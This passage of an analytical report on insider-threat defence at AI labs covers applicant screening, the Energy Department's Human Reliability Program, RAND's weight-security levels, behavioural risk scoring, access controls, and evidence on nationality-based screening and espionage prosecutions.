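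The first obstacle Baweja and colleagues describe is cost. Researchers recommend using several tests and other sources of information for each applicant, and qualified people have to administer and interpret them. One method designed for security relies on a clinician's judgement instead of the applicant's answers to a questionnaire. The interview and scoring take three to three and a half hours per person. Testing everyone at the invented company with 5,000 employees would take 15,000 to 17,500 hours, or roughly nine clinicians working full-time for a year. Testing only the 500 people with access to the most valuable systems would take one clinician about a year. In a trial at the Energy Department, clinicians thought the method added value but worried about the time it took. Their opinion is encouraging but doesn't show that the scores predict attacks.

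Baweja and colleagues cite research suggesting that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. Someone planted in the company has even more reason to do so, and websites explain how to falsify the results of some tests. Suppose a test would normally catch four of the five future offenders at the invented company. If half of those four fooled it, the test would catch only two offenders and could still flag up to 250 innocent people.

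Baweja and colleagues recommend using tests with built-in scales that detect suspicious patterns of answers, such as an applicant claiming to have almost no faults. The MMPI is one such test. These scales can show that a result is unreliable but not why the person answered that way, and most people who exaggerate their virtues in a job application are just trying to get the job.

Screening can also do harm. It may put off good applicants, lower morale and make staff feel that the employer is profiling them. If people think they could lose a job over a mental health problem, they may avoid treatment, which could make the problem worse. The tests may also reject people who would do a particular job well under the right manager.

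Baweja and colleagues conclude that testing everyone would be premature, which seems right. The best argument for testing, which they also make, is that one successful attack could cost more than the whole programme. They note that the link between personality and insider attacks is probably small, but may be as strong as the accepted link between intelligence and occupational success. However, the argument works only if the test would have stopped the attack, and the research cannot yet show that.

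They advised the department to start with the highest-risk posts. They also advised it to assess existing employees when coworkers or supervisors report a concern, because risk changes over time. Since attacks are too rare to show an effect, they proposed measuring ordinary misconduct before and after any expansion of testing. Organisations seldom do such studies and rarely publish the ones they do.

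### The Human Reliability Program

The US Energy Department goes much further for people who work with nuclear weapons. Its Human Reliability Program covers staff and contractors who have access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material, handle nuclear explosives, or know the weaknesses in the systems that protect them during transport. Managers can nominate other posts that could seriously affect national security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires them to consider first whether physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and to adopt those controls if feasible.

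Candidates need a "Q" clearance, which allows access to top-secret nuclear information. They must also pass the following steps, which the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, a guide for employees, describes:

| Step | Before certification | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's review | Yes | Every year |
| Medical assessment | Yes | Every year |
| Interview with a psychologist | Yes | Every year |
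| Psychological test | Yes | Every three years, or sooner if warranted |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Yes | At random, at least once every 12 months |
| Management evaluation and security-file review | Yes | Every year |

Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. Certified staff must tell a doctor or psychologist in the programme about any condition that needs medication or treatment, and they must report worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. The guide's examples of such behaviour range from threats and drug use to moodiness, repeated absence and seeming unusually stressed.

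The regulation requires officials to resolve any doubt against the individual. The department therefore accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous people, which is easier to justify for someone guarding weapons-grade material than for most software engineers. The regulation also reduces the harm from false alarms. A supervisor who removes someone from nuclear duties must give them the reasons in writing within 24 hours, and the removal alone is not grounds for stopping their pay.

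Officials may then reinstate the person, ask them to resolve the problem (for example, through rehabilitation), or revoke their certification. If officials revoke it, the person has 20 working days to request reconsideration or a hearing. At the hearing, the person can call witnesses and bring a lawyer, at their own expense.

The programme is probably best at finding people whose judgement has suffered from drink, drugs, illness or stress. That matters for safety as well as security, because an impaired worker can cause a nuclear accident without meaning to. The programme is less suited to finding a sober, healthy person who spies out of conviction. Ana Montes, for example, might well have been praised in a supervisor's annual review. It is also hard to establish whether the programme prevents attacks, because a site with no known saboteur may never have had one.

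An AI company would find it hard to copy the medical side of the programme or to justify it for most staff. It could more easily adopt the rule about trying other controls first. For example, if the company requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, it has less need to ask about either person's drinking.

### Company checks and government clearance

A government can find out more about an applicant than a private employer can, and can impose heavier penalties for lying. The American systems compare roughly as follows:

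| | Company check | Security clearance | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Depends largely on consent; the employer can refuse the job | Applicants sign releases for their records; deliberately lying on the form is a crime | Requires a clearance, plus consent to medical, drug and alcohol tests |
| Information | Commercial record searches, references, public sources | Also government files and interviews with people who know the applicant | Also medical and psychological results |
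| Time before sensitive work | Usually days or weeks | Often months | The clearance, plus the assessments |
| Later checks | Often none | Periodic reinvestigation or continuing checks of records | Recertification every 12 months |
| Appeal | Usually limited to correcting errors in a report | Written reasons and a chance to appeal | Reconsideration or a hearing |

Applicants for security clearance do not normally take the nuclear programme's psychological tests. They answer questions about mental health on a form, the SF-86. In 2017 the government narrowed those questions after research into which conditions affect how people handle secrets. According to Baweja and colleagues, they now cover certain serious diagnoses, such as psychotic and bipolar disorders, as well as psychiatric hospital stays and court-ordered treatment. An applicant who reports one of these may need further assessment.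 Some intelligence agencies, however, require a clinical assessment of every applicant.

Some people with security clearances have still become spies or leakers. Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation. The Army had warnings about Chelsea Manning but handled them badly.

These cases show why an employer should not relax its other precautions when someone arrives with a clearance, especially if the last investigation was years ago. They do not prove that clearance is useless. In most government jobs, only cleared people can reach secrets, so nearly everyone who betrays them will have a clearance. Nobody knows how many would-be spies the process has turned away or discouraged from applying.

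### What AI labs do, and what others have proposed

AI companies publish little about how they vet applicants. OpenAI has advertised for an insider risk investigator and Anthropic has announced office sweeps, but these measures concern current staff and existing premises, and neither company's statement describes the checks an applicant must pass. Both statements are also unverified.

The research organisation RAND made the most detailed proposals in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes five levels of security, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker. Level 3, meant to stop insiders and organised cybercriminals, is the first to include background checks for all employees. At that level, people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems would also undergo "extensive screening" every six months, twice as often as the nuclear programme recertifies its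 staff. Level 4 adds occasional integrity testing of employees and vetting of investors and others in positions of influence.

According to RAND, many of the experts it consulted thought that many organisations already have many of its measures in place, especially at the lower levels. This is little evidence of how common vetting is, because levels 1 and 2 do not include background checks.

RAND's six-monthly screening is easiest to justify if few people need it. Level 3 would limit the most flexible forms of access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on them with restricted output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. That is at most 170 people, plus anyone with access to other sensitive systems. If each round wrongly flagged 5% of those 170, the company would have about 17 false alarms a year, which is manageable if it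 investigates them discreetly.

The proposal is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom it classed as experts on insider threats. The interviewees disagreed most about the measures at levels 4 and 5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The proposal also doesn't define "extensive screening". Repeating a credit check twice a year is cheap and may reveal new debts, but repeating a personality test that often would mostly measure the same traits again.

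RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers research methods that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train. These methods are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can explain some of them in a conversation. At level 3, the study proposes background screening for new hires in roles such as sensitive research and security. At level 4, people with access to the most sensitive methods would have to disclose relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. Such a rule might have required Alfozan to report the messages that prosecutors describe, though a person with something to hide could choose not to report them. The rule would also tell employers a lot about the private lives of people who have done nothing wrong.

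At level 5, only people with a government clearance, or who had passed an equivalent check, could see certain methods. This would benefit a lab mainly because investigators could check applicants against intelligence files that no company can see. It would help most against people planted by a foreign state, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it an imperfect defence even against them. They rely mainly on dividing up the information so that no single employee can learn all of it.

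Requiring clearances would also create problems for the labs. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, while the labs recruit from many countries. According to the study, a company would need to start building a supply of cleared staff long before it needed them, probably with government help. Officials would also gain some control over who can do research at a private company, and a researcher who criticised government policy might worry about losing their clearance. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a small team that protects the most dangerous models, but they would be much harder to justify for a whole lab. The study does not recommend that every company adopt its highest level.

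Another suggestion is to screen applicants for the dark triad of personality traits. Even if this never prevented sabotage, it might help a lab hire fewer bullies and liars. But the most calculating applicants may be the best at hiding the traits, and nothing in the public record suggests that a test would have identified Ding. A badly designed test could also reject blunt, argumentative people, some of whom might be the first to tell a manager that a model is unsafe.

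A lab could study whether such tests help without using them to reject anyone. It could ask new staff to volunteer, keep their scores from managers, and check a few years later whether the high scorers had broken more security rules. Volunteers would have less reason to lie than applicants do, so the lab would still need to confirm good results under real hiring conditions, but poor results would be a good reason to drop the tests.

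## Watching for warning signs after hiring, and acting on them

Vetting cannot detect an intention that a person has not yet formed, so employers also watch for warning signs after they hire someone. They can use evidence that was not available during vetting, such as logs of the files the person opens, complaints in the personnel file and reports from colleagues. Some employers combine these records into a risk score and have an analyst review the people who score highest.

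### How a risk score is made

Access logs are the richest source of warning signs because computers create them automatically. They show who opened, copied or sent a file, when, and from which machine. Personnel files add events such as a resignation or a disciplinary warning, and colleagues may report threats. For example, Anthropic's job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator* describes someone who would sort through alerts and study data from three kinds of software: one collects logs from across the company, another looks for confidential data leaving it, and a third looks for unusual behaviour by people or machines.

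Raw counts mean little, because an engineer who trains models may move more data in a day than a lawyer does in a year. So the software works out a baseline, the normal level of activity for each person or for people in similar jobs. Suppose an engineer copies 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical variation from day to day) of 10. If she copies 90 files one day, she is five standard deviations above her baseline, and software with a threshold of three will flag it. She may be stealing files or moving her project to a new server. Comparing her with her teammates helps to tell which if they are all moving their projects too.

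If an employee is already breaking the rules when monitoring software sets a baseline for their behavior, the baseline can also include the misconduct. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for nearly a year, so software that set his baseline during that time might have treated the uploads as normal.

Next, the company gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of those a person shows. In the invented example below, unusual downloads count for 5 points, access to systems outside the person's job for 4, a resignation for 3 and a colleague's complaint for 2. An analyst reviews anyone with at least 7 points. The last column shows the scores when a complaint counts for 4 points instead of 2.

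| Employee | Indicators | Score if a complaint counts for 2 | Score if a complaint counts for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Unusual downloads, resignation | 8 (flagged) | 8 (flagged) |
| Ben | Access outside his job, complaint | 6 | 8 (flagged) |
| Chloe | Resignation, complaint | 5 | 7 (flagged) |
| Dan | Unusual downloads | 5 | 5 |

The number of flagged people rises from one to three, although none of the four has done anything new. Chloe is now under review because she resigned and a colleague complained about her. Dan is not, even though he has copied far more files than usual. Lowering the threshold to 5 would flag Dan, but also everyone else who downloads heavily on a single day.

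In principle, the weights should come from likelihood ratios. The ratios of independent indicators multiply, so their logarithms can be added like points. With logarithms to base 2, an indicator that is twice as common among offenders as among other employees gets one point, and one that is 16 times as common gets four. Each point doubles the odds that the person is an offender. If 1 employee in 1,000 is an offender, someone needs about ten points to have an even chance of being one. Ten independent indicators with a ratio of 2 would be enough, but someone with only two or three would almost certainly be innocent.

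Hardly anyone knows these ratios, so score designers usually choose the weights by judgement. That makes the last step, human review, more important. An analyst needs to see the records behind a score, because they can't tell from a total of 8 whether the points came from copied files or from a quarrel.

### Weights based on expert opinion

Much of the research on choosing indicators and weights comes from Frank Greitzer, who worked on insider risk at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Greitzer (2019) argues that security programmes concentrate on the data that is easiest to get, so they most often miss the human side of the problem.

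*Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) describes an early model meant to fill that gap without personality tests. It used behaviour that a manager could notice, such as absenteeism and disgruntlement. The model was a Bayesian network, which starts with a probability and revises it for each sign that a person shows or doesn't show. Personnel staff helped design it. The team compared its results with the opinions of personnel and management professionals about 24 invented cases, and reported strong agreement.

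The model can therefore reproduce an experienced personnel manager's judgments, which could be useful in a company too large for one manager to know everybody, but those judgments about who will attack may still be wrong. The team's review of earlier research shows why future attackers are hard to identify. It cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of employees engage in "antagonistic" misuse of computers, which ranges from gambling at work to breaching confidentiality. At the hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, that would be 250 to 500 people, of whom at most five are future offenders.

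Later work had the same limitation. In *Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk* (2013), Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues again compared several versions of the model with professionals' opinions, and also tried to infer personality from the words people used in emails. In *Bayesian network model for predicting insider threats* (2013), Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues surveyed ordinary people to measure the characteristics that earlier research had linked to malicious insiders. Such a survey can show how those characteristics relate to one another, but not which respondents would betray an employer.

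Greitzer's larger project is a catalogue called SOFIT, short for Sociotechnical and Organizational Factors for Insider Threat. It lists 271 individual factors and 49 organisational ones, such as poor security practices. It doesn't specify how to measure them, so a company that wanted to track "excessive personal use of work computer" would have to decide what to count, for instance visits to websites unrelated to work.

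In *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, Greitzer, Purl and colleagues asked 13 experts to rate 202 of the individual factors from 0 (no concern) to 100 (gravest concern). Seven of the experts then each ranked 45 invented cases, which listed two to five indicators apiece. One case the researchers considered high-risk combined a resignation, extreme discontent, a strong reaction to being disciplined, a large data transfer and a secret way back into the system.

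The team then tested how well different scoring rules reproduced the experts' rankings. R² is the share of the variation in the rankings that a rule accounts for, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Scoring rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Count the indicators | 0.26 |
| Weight each indicator by its role, such as predisposition or triggering event | 0.42 |
| Add up the experts' ratings of the indicators | 0.48 |
| Weight each indicator by its category, such as data transfers | 0.54 |
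| Fit a separate weight to each indicator | 0.76 |

Counting all warning signs equally did poorly, which is a problem for scoring systems that do so, such as the critical pathway's. But the 0.76 is probably much too high. If that rule had a separate weight for each of the 202 indicators, it would be expected to reach about 0.64 even on 315 random rankings, because it would have so many weights to adjust. The category rule is more trustworthy because it used only 29 weights.

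The experts worried most about data transfers, unusual network activity and major security violations. Criminal records and financial concerns had little effect on their rankings, and the "dark triad" of personality traits had almost none. Employers therefore screen applicants partly for things that these experts barely consider once they can see what a person does. The low weight for narcissism may partly reflect the design of the cases. No case had more than five indicators, so one that included narcissism had less room for something alarming, such as a deleted audit log. Greitzer and colleagues make this point about predispositions generally.

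The study has no figure for how closely the experts agreed. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, and experts who know each other may have learned from the same famous cases. The models also leave out anything that lowers the risk, so a supportive manager or a resolved dispute cannot bring a score down.

Nobody tested the scores on real offenders. Greitzer and colleagues say that expert rankings are a substitute for such a test, and that only trials in real workplaces, where the researchers know who did what, could show whether the approach works.

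### Why results on artificial data don't settle the matter

Machine-learning software can set the weights without experts if it has enough examples of offenders and harmless staff. Companies have few known offenders and rarely share their employees' records, so many researchers use artificial data that CERT created. It records logins, emails, web visits, file activity and the use of removable drives at a fictitious company where some employees follow malicious scenarios. One widely used version has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious.

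Software that finds nearly all 70 can detect the scenarios that CERT's researchers wrote, but a real thief may behave differently. The harmless employees are artificial too, which may matter more because real staff change projects, cover for sick colleagues, work all night before a deadline and try out new software, and each of these can look like an anomaly. If a simulation has too little of this variety, the false-alarm rate will look lower than it would be in a real company.

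The choice of measure can make the results look better still. If a test covers 1,000 employees for 500 days and 1,000 of the 500,000 daily records are malicious, a program that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. Researchers also often put some of an offender's days in the training data and the rest in the test data, so the program may recognise the person instead of the misconduct.

Artificial data is still useful for comparing two programs or finding faults in them. To learn how a program would perform on its own staff, a company could run it for several months without acting on the results, then count how many flags had innocent explanations. This would give a realistic false-alarm rate. The company could also ask a few trusted employees to stage harmless thefts and see how many the program caught. This would give a rough idea of sensitivity, though volunteers copying dummy files are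 not under the same pressures as real thieves.

### Monitoring and access at AI labs

AI companies have been hiring people to do this work. According to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, the labour-market research company Revelio Labs says counter-intelligence hiring is new at the leading AI companies, and most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has hired people with US intelligence backgrounds for "internal risk" roles monitoring its employees. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

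According to its job advertisement, the investigator would interview employees, help to develop risk indicators, work with the legal, personnel and IT departments, and use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up investigations. None of this shows which indicators Anthropic uses, how many people it flags or how often the flags are right. The company has a reason to keep checking people after it hires them. In its stock-market filing, as quoted by Constantin, Anthropic says that people seeking jobs under false identities have already targeted it.

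Some companies also use physical barriers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. Such barriers reduce the number of people who could overhear a discussion or hide a recorder, but they don't stop someone who works inside the restricted area from doing either.

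Digital access seems to have been much wider. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based partly on accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could access the code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Employees had warned senior leaders and the board about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

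OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. Both accounts can be true, because a repository without weights can still contain valuable research methods. One of Reuters' sources said that in August OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

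AI tools make wide access riskier. The shared repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to illegally intercepting communications, according to The Straits Times.

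Companies can use the same kind of tool for investigations. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a claim that OpenAI's security staff give the text of a leaked story to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool then looks for files or channels that contain the leaked information and lists who had access to them. The claim comes from one unnamed source who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker. If hundreds of people could open a document, the list is very weak evidence against any of them. The list could also expose an employee who made a lawful disclosure.

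There is firmer evidence that OpenAI uses AI to sort ordinary security alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI says that AI systems assess almost all alerts before an analyst sees them, and that people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. Most of these alerts presumably have nothing to do with insiders. In insider cases, leaving the final decision to a person would protect an employee only if that person had the time and evidence to disagree with the software.

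Companies may also leave their top executives unmonitored. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive. That figure is one man's impression, but executives have wide access to sensitive plans, and a security team may hesitate to question the person who sets its budget.

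### What should follow a flag

An analyst who knows the employee's duties should review a flag before the employee's manager hears about it. Many flags will have a simple explanation, and the manager may be involved in the quarrel that raised the score. If the analyst is still concerned after this check, the personnel, legal and IT departments can each add something the analyst lacks. If the employee has criticised a senior executive, that executive should not take part in the review.

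What the company does next should depend on what the review finds. A reasonable set of responses would be:

| Finding | Response | What to tell the employee |
|---|---|---|
| The activity was part of the job | Close the flag and correct the baseline | Usually nothing, if staff already know that such checks happen |
| The person is distressed or has a grievance, but has broken no rule | Offer help, or deal with the grievance, outside the security process | That the company wants to help, and what it can offer |
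| The person has access that the job doesn't require | Remove it | The reason, and how to ask for it back |
| There is evidence of theft or sabotage | Preserve the logs, suspend access and investigate fully | The allegation and the evidence, once it is safe from deletion, and how to appeal |

The timing of the conversation matters most in the last case. An investigator who questions someone before properly searching the logs, as Google's did with Ding, cannot check a denial against the evidence. But a company that investigates someone in secret for months may lose the chance to resolve a misunderstanding. When a private company restricts an employee's access, it could copy the US Energy Department's rule for nuclear staff and give written reasons within 24 hours. It could also let someone outside the original investigation hear any appeal.

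When a flag has an innocent explanation, the firm should also close it and remove its points from the employee's score. Otherwise, the next small anomaly may push the employee over the threshold again.

How managers respond to warning signs can increase the danger. Shaw and Fischer's 2005 study of ten attacks by IT staff, which Greitzer and colleagues quote, found that nine of the ten attackers were in a serious crisis at work. Some had been disgruntled for more than a year. Managers knew about the problems weeks or months before the attack but often failed to intervene, or intervened in ways that made matters worse. Shaw and Fischer concluded that timely help could have prevented most of the attacks.

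That conclusion is plausible, but ten cases without a comparison group can't establish it. Some of the ten might have attacked no matter what their managers did. Still, if an employee is harmless, a manager loses little by trying to fix a legitimate grievance early, and more by starting a disciplinary case.

Shaw warns that managers can also overreact, sometimes treating employees' harmless contacts as a threat and so raising the risk. He also tells security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is safe. Therapy often helps, but he knows of many cases where it did not prevent an insider act. A company should therefore base access on what the job requires, and offer counselling because the employee may benefit from it.

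In 2016, CERT's researchers reported exploratory work on "perceived organisational support", the degree to which employees believe that their employer values their work and cares about them. They found less deliberate misconduct by insiders at organisations where this support seemed stronger, and recommended that employers combine monitoring with fair treatment, recognition and help. Greitzer (2022) also favours focusing on the well-being of staff and the organisation over a punitive "law enforcement" approach.

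Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a company that has just suffered a theft may tighten its rules and question its staff, who then feel less supported. A better test would introduce the same support, such as a faster grievance process, in some departments before others and compare the number of ordinary security violations in the two groups, because attacks would be too rare to compare. Decent management is worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent sabotage, since most of the people who benefit would never have harmed the company.

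### Measures that need no profile

A company can also make it harder for anyone to do serious damage, without deciding who is likely to try. It can give people access only to the files and systems they need for their work, and require a second authorised person to approve dangerous steps, such as copying a model's weights. When someone leaves, it can promptly close their accounts and change any shared passwords they used.

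| Measure | Where it would have helped | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | An employee who reads about projects unrelated to their work | Theft of material that a person needs for their job, as in most of CERT's theft cases | Slower research and more requests for access |
| Two-person approval | Davis Lu's "kill switch", if a reviewer had read the code before it went live | Two insiders acting together, or a reviewer who approves everything | Staff time and delays in emergencies |
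| Prompt removal of access | Former employees who log back in to delete data | Files already taken and code already planted | Coordination between personnel and IT departments |

Suppose that all 5,000 employees at the invented company can open a valuable repository but only 100 need it. If the company limits access to those 100, and the five future offenders are spread evenly across the staff, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any of the five can still open it. By comparison, the screening test described earlier caught four of the five but also flagged about 250 innocent people. This comparison overstates the benefit of narrow access in one respect, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the 100 employees who still have access.

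Restricting each employee's access to a few projects also limits what an outsider can reach by taking over that employee's account. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared code repository, according to The Indian Express.

Restricting access slows work, particularly research. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and helps them combine ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A lab can limit the delay by restricting only the material that would be most damaging to lose, and by answering requests for access within hours. It should also give safety staff the access their jobs require, because otherwise fewer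 people will be able to notice a dangerous model.

Requiring two-person approval for everything takes a lot of staff time. If 100 people each need one approval a day and each review takes five minutes, the company spends about 40 hours a week on reviews. Reviewers with a long queue also tend to approve requests without reading them, so it is better to reserve the rule for steps that are rare and hard to undo, such as exporting weights, deleting backups or changing who has access. Two employees working together can defeat the rule, but about four in five of the thieves in CERT's cases had no inside accomplice.

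Removing access promptly is the least burdensome measure, and the sabotage cases provide the best evidence for it. In the 2005 study, a quarter of the saboteurs attacked employers who had never disabled their access. Shaw and Fischer found that attacks came anywhere from a few hours to two months after a dismissal, so leaving some accounts open for another month is dangerous. The personnel department should tell IT about a dismissal before the employee hears of it, and IT should work from a complete list of the person's accounts, shared passwords, devices and automated jobs. Nobody has to judge whether the leaver is angry, and if the company does the same for everyone, an employee leaving on good terms has no reason to take it personally.

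## Nationality, health and other protected traits

After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, some investors and campaigners called for AI companies to scrutinise or stop hiring foreign staff. The argument for weighing nationality is that a state can coerce its citizens, whatever they are like themselves. It can order them to help its intelligence services, as a Chinese law of 2017 does, and punish their relatives at home if they refuse. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as head of the US Justice Department's national security division, Olsen (2022) described an alleged Chinese campaign to force people to return to China. Prosecutors said its agents had threatened one man's daughter on social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that his family would be harmed. The same pressure could work on an engineer with secrets, although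 the campaign did not target engineers for their secrets.

One argument against excluding applicants by nationality is that a foreign intelligence service does not have to recruit its own nationals. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were all Americans who spied for other countries. If a service learns that a company won't hire people from its country, it can approach someone else who works there.

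Screening by nationality may also cause a company to miss useful warnings. The security team badly needs to hear from an employee whose parents have been threatened. If she expects to lose her project for reporting the threat, she has a reason to keep quiet.

### How many people a nationality rule would affect

American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026, Just Security) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a count in which 38% of authors at leading AI conferences, wherever they now work, took their first degree in China. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski et al. 2025) says that most AI specialists with doctorates in the United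 States were born abroad.

Many of these people have since become citizens, so the share who are foreign nationals is below 70%. The AI companies don't publish that share. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, estimated in April 2026 that a significant number of its staff were not US citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026). She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

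Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees at the invented company come from one country, and each of them is ten times as likely to offend as anyone else. The company still expects five offenders in total. If x is the risk for everyone else, then 4,000x + 1,000 × 10x = 5, so x is 1 in 2,800 and the risk for the 1,000 is 1 in 280. Excluding all 1,000 would remove about 3.6 expected offenders and more than 996 innocent people, and leave about 1.4 expected offenders. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about the group's risk.

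| Group's risk compared with everyone else's (assumed) | Risk for each person in the group | Offenders removed | Innocent people removed | Offenders left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 999 | 4.0 |
| Twice | 1 in 600 | 1.7 | 998 | 3.3 |
| Ten times | 1 in 280 | 3.6 | 996 | 1.4 |
| Fifty times | 1 in 216 | 4.6 | 995 | 0.4 |

If the group has ten times the ordinary risk, excluding it loses the company about 279 innocent people for each offender. The screening test in the earlier example flagged four of the five offenders and only 250 innocent people, and the people it flagged were given a second look rather than excluded. Even at fifty times the risk, more than 99% of the group would never offend. The company would also have to fill 1,000 jobs, and at the ordinary risk the replacements would include an average of about 0.4 offenders.

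Nobody has measured the real multiple for any country. The figure of ten was chosen to favour exclusion, and the result is still poor. A cost-benefit analysis by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, similarly found that the harm from foreign-born spies was too small to justify banning travel and immigration from China, but did justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing laws.

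The argument that one stolen set of model weights might matter more than 279 careers applies only to the few posts from which someone could steal the weights. A company can protect those posts by limiting access and requiring a second person's approval, which also guards against offenders whom a nationality rule would not exclude.

### Andrew Kim's study of prosecutions

Prosecutions are the obvious place to look for differences between groups. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, studied people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, the American law that covers trade-secret theft and economic espionage. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) analysed 136 cases with 187 defendants from 1997 to 2015. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) extended this to 190 cases with 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020. Kim carried out the second study with the Committee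 of 100, a Chinese-American organisation that campaigns against discrimination.

Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names and checked unclear ones online. In the larger sample, 137 defendants had Western names (including Hispanic and Eastern European names), 104 had Chinese names and 25 had other Asian names. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and more than half from 2009 on.

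| Outcome in the 2021 study | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Sent to prison, if convicted | 51% | 80% | 75% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release about the charges | 51% | 83% | 80% |

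The first row is the best evidence of unfair treatment. If people of Chinese descent stole more secrets, that would explain why prosecutors charge more of them, but it would not obviously explain why a larger share of the cases fail. Kim suggests that prosecutors charge Asian suspects too early, on weaker evidence, because the suspects fit an image of a spy or seem likely to flee. In 2015, for example, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending secret plans for a "pocket heater" to China. The plans were for a different device and were available in a public patent. Prosecutors learned this only after his arrest, and then dropped the charges.

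Kim's data have several limits, most of which he acknowledges:

- A failed prosecution does not prove innocence. Prosecutors may drop charges in return for testimony, or because a judge excludes key evidence. The 2021 report's summary nevertheless describes these defendants as "falsely accused".
- The groups are small. In the 2018 study, only ten Chinese defendants were "possibly innocent".
- Kim could not compare the value of what people stole, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more serious thefts.
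- He assumed that defendants were US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, which may overcount citizens.
- The 2021 outcomes leave out 17 people charged while abroad, all but one of Chinese descent. Counting them as guilty would lower the Chinese rate of failed cases.

*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises research that also found that defendants of Chinese heritage were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed, and received harsher sentences if found guilty. Stock markets reacted much less to an alleged theft when the defendant was of Chinese descent. If share prices reflect the damage, this counts against the idea that these defendants got longer sentences because they stole more valuable secrets.

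Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, argues that Kim's methods are flawed and that nationality, not ethnicity, explains the cases linked to China. Kim's figures are a poor test of this claim because he classed half of the defendants of Chinese descent as US citizens, and that half may include people whose nationality was simply not stated.

Even if Mulvenon is right, an employer could not turn the finding into a risk score. Like the other case collections, the court records include no comparison group of people who stole nothing. They also depend on where investigators look, so if the FBI searches mainly for thefts that benefit China, it will find more of those and fewer of the others. Even so, 42% of the defendants in the 2021 study allegedly stole for an American person or business, and 46% allegedly stole for China.

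### The China Initiative and its end

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the clearest example of a security programme organised around one country. The first Trump administration launched it in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that the initiative had produced several guilty verdicts, some for clear espionage and technology theft and others for what seemed to be minor administrative breaches. According to Kim, most of the charges did not allege attempted theft.

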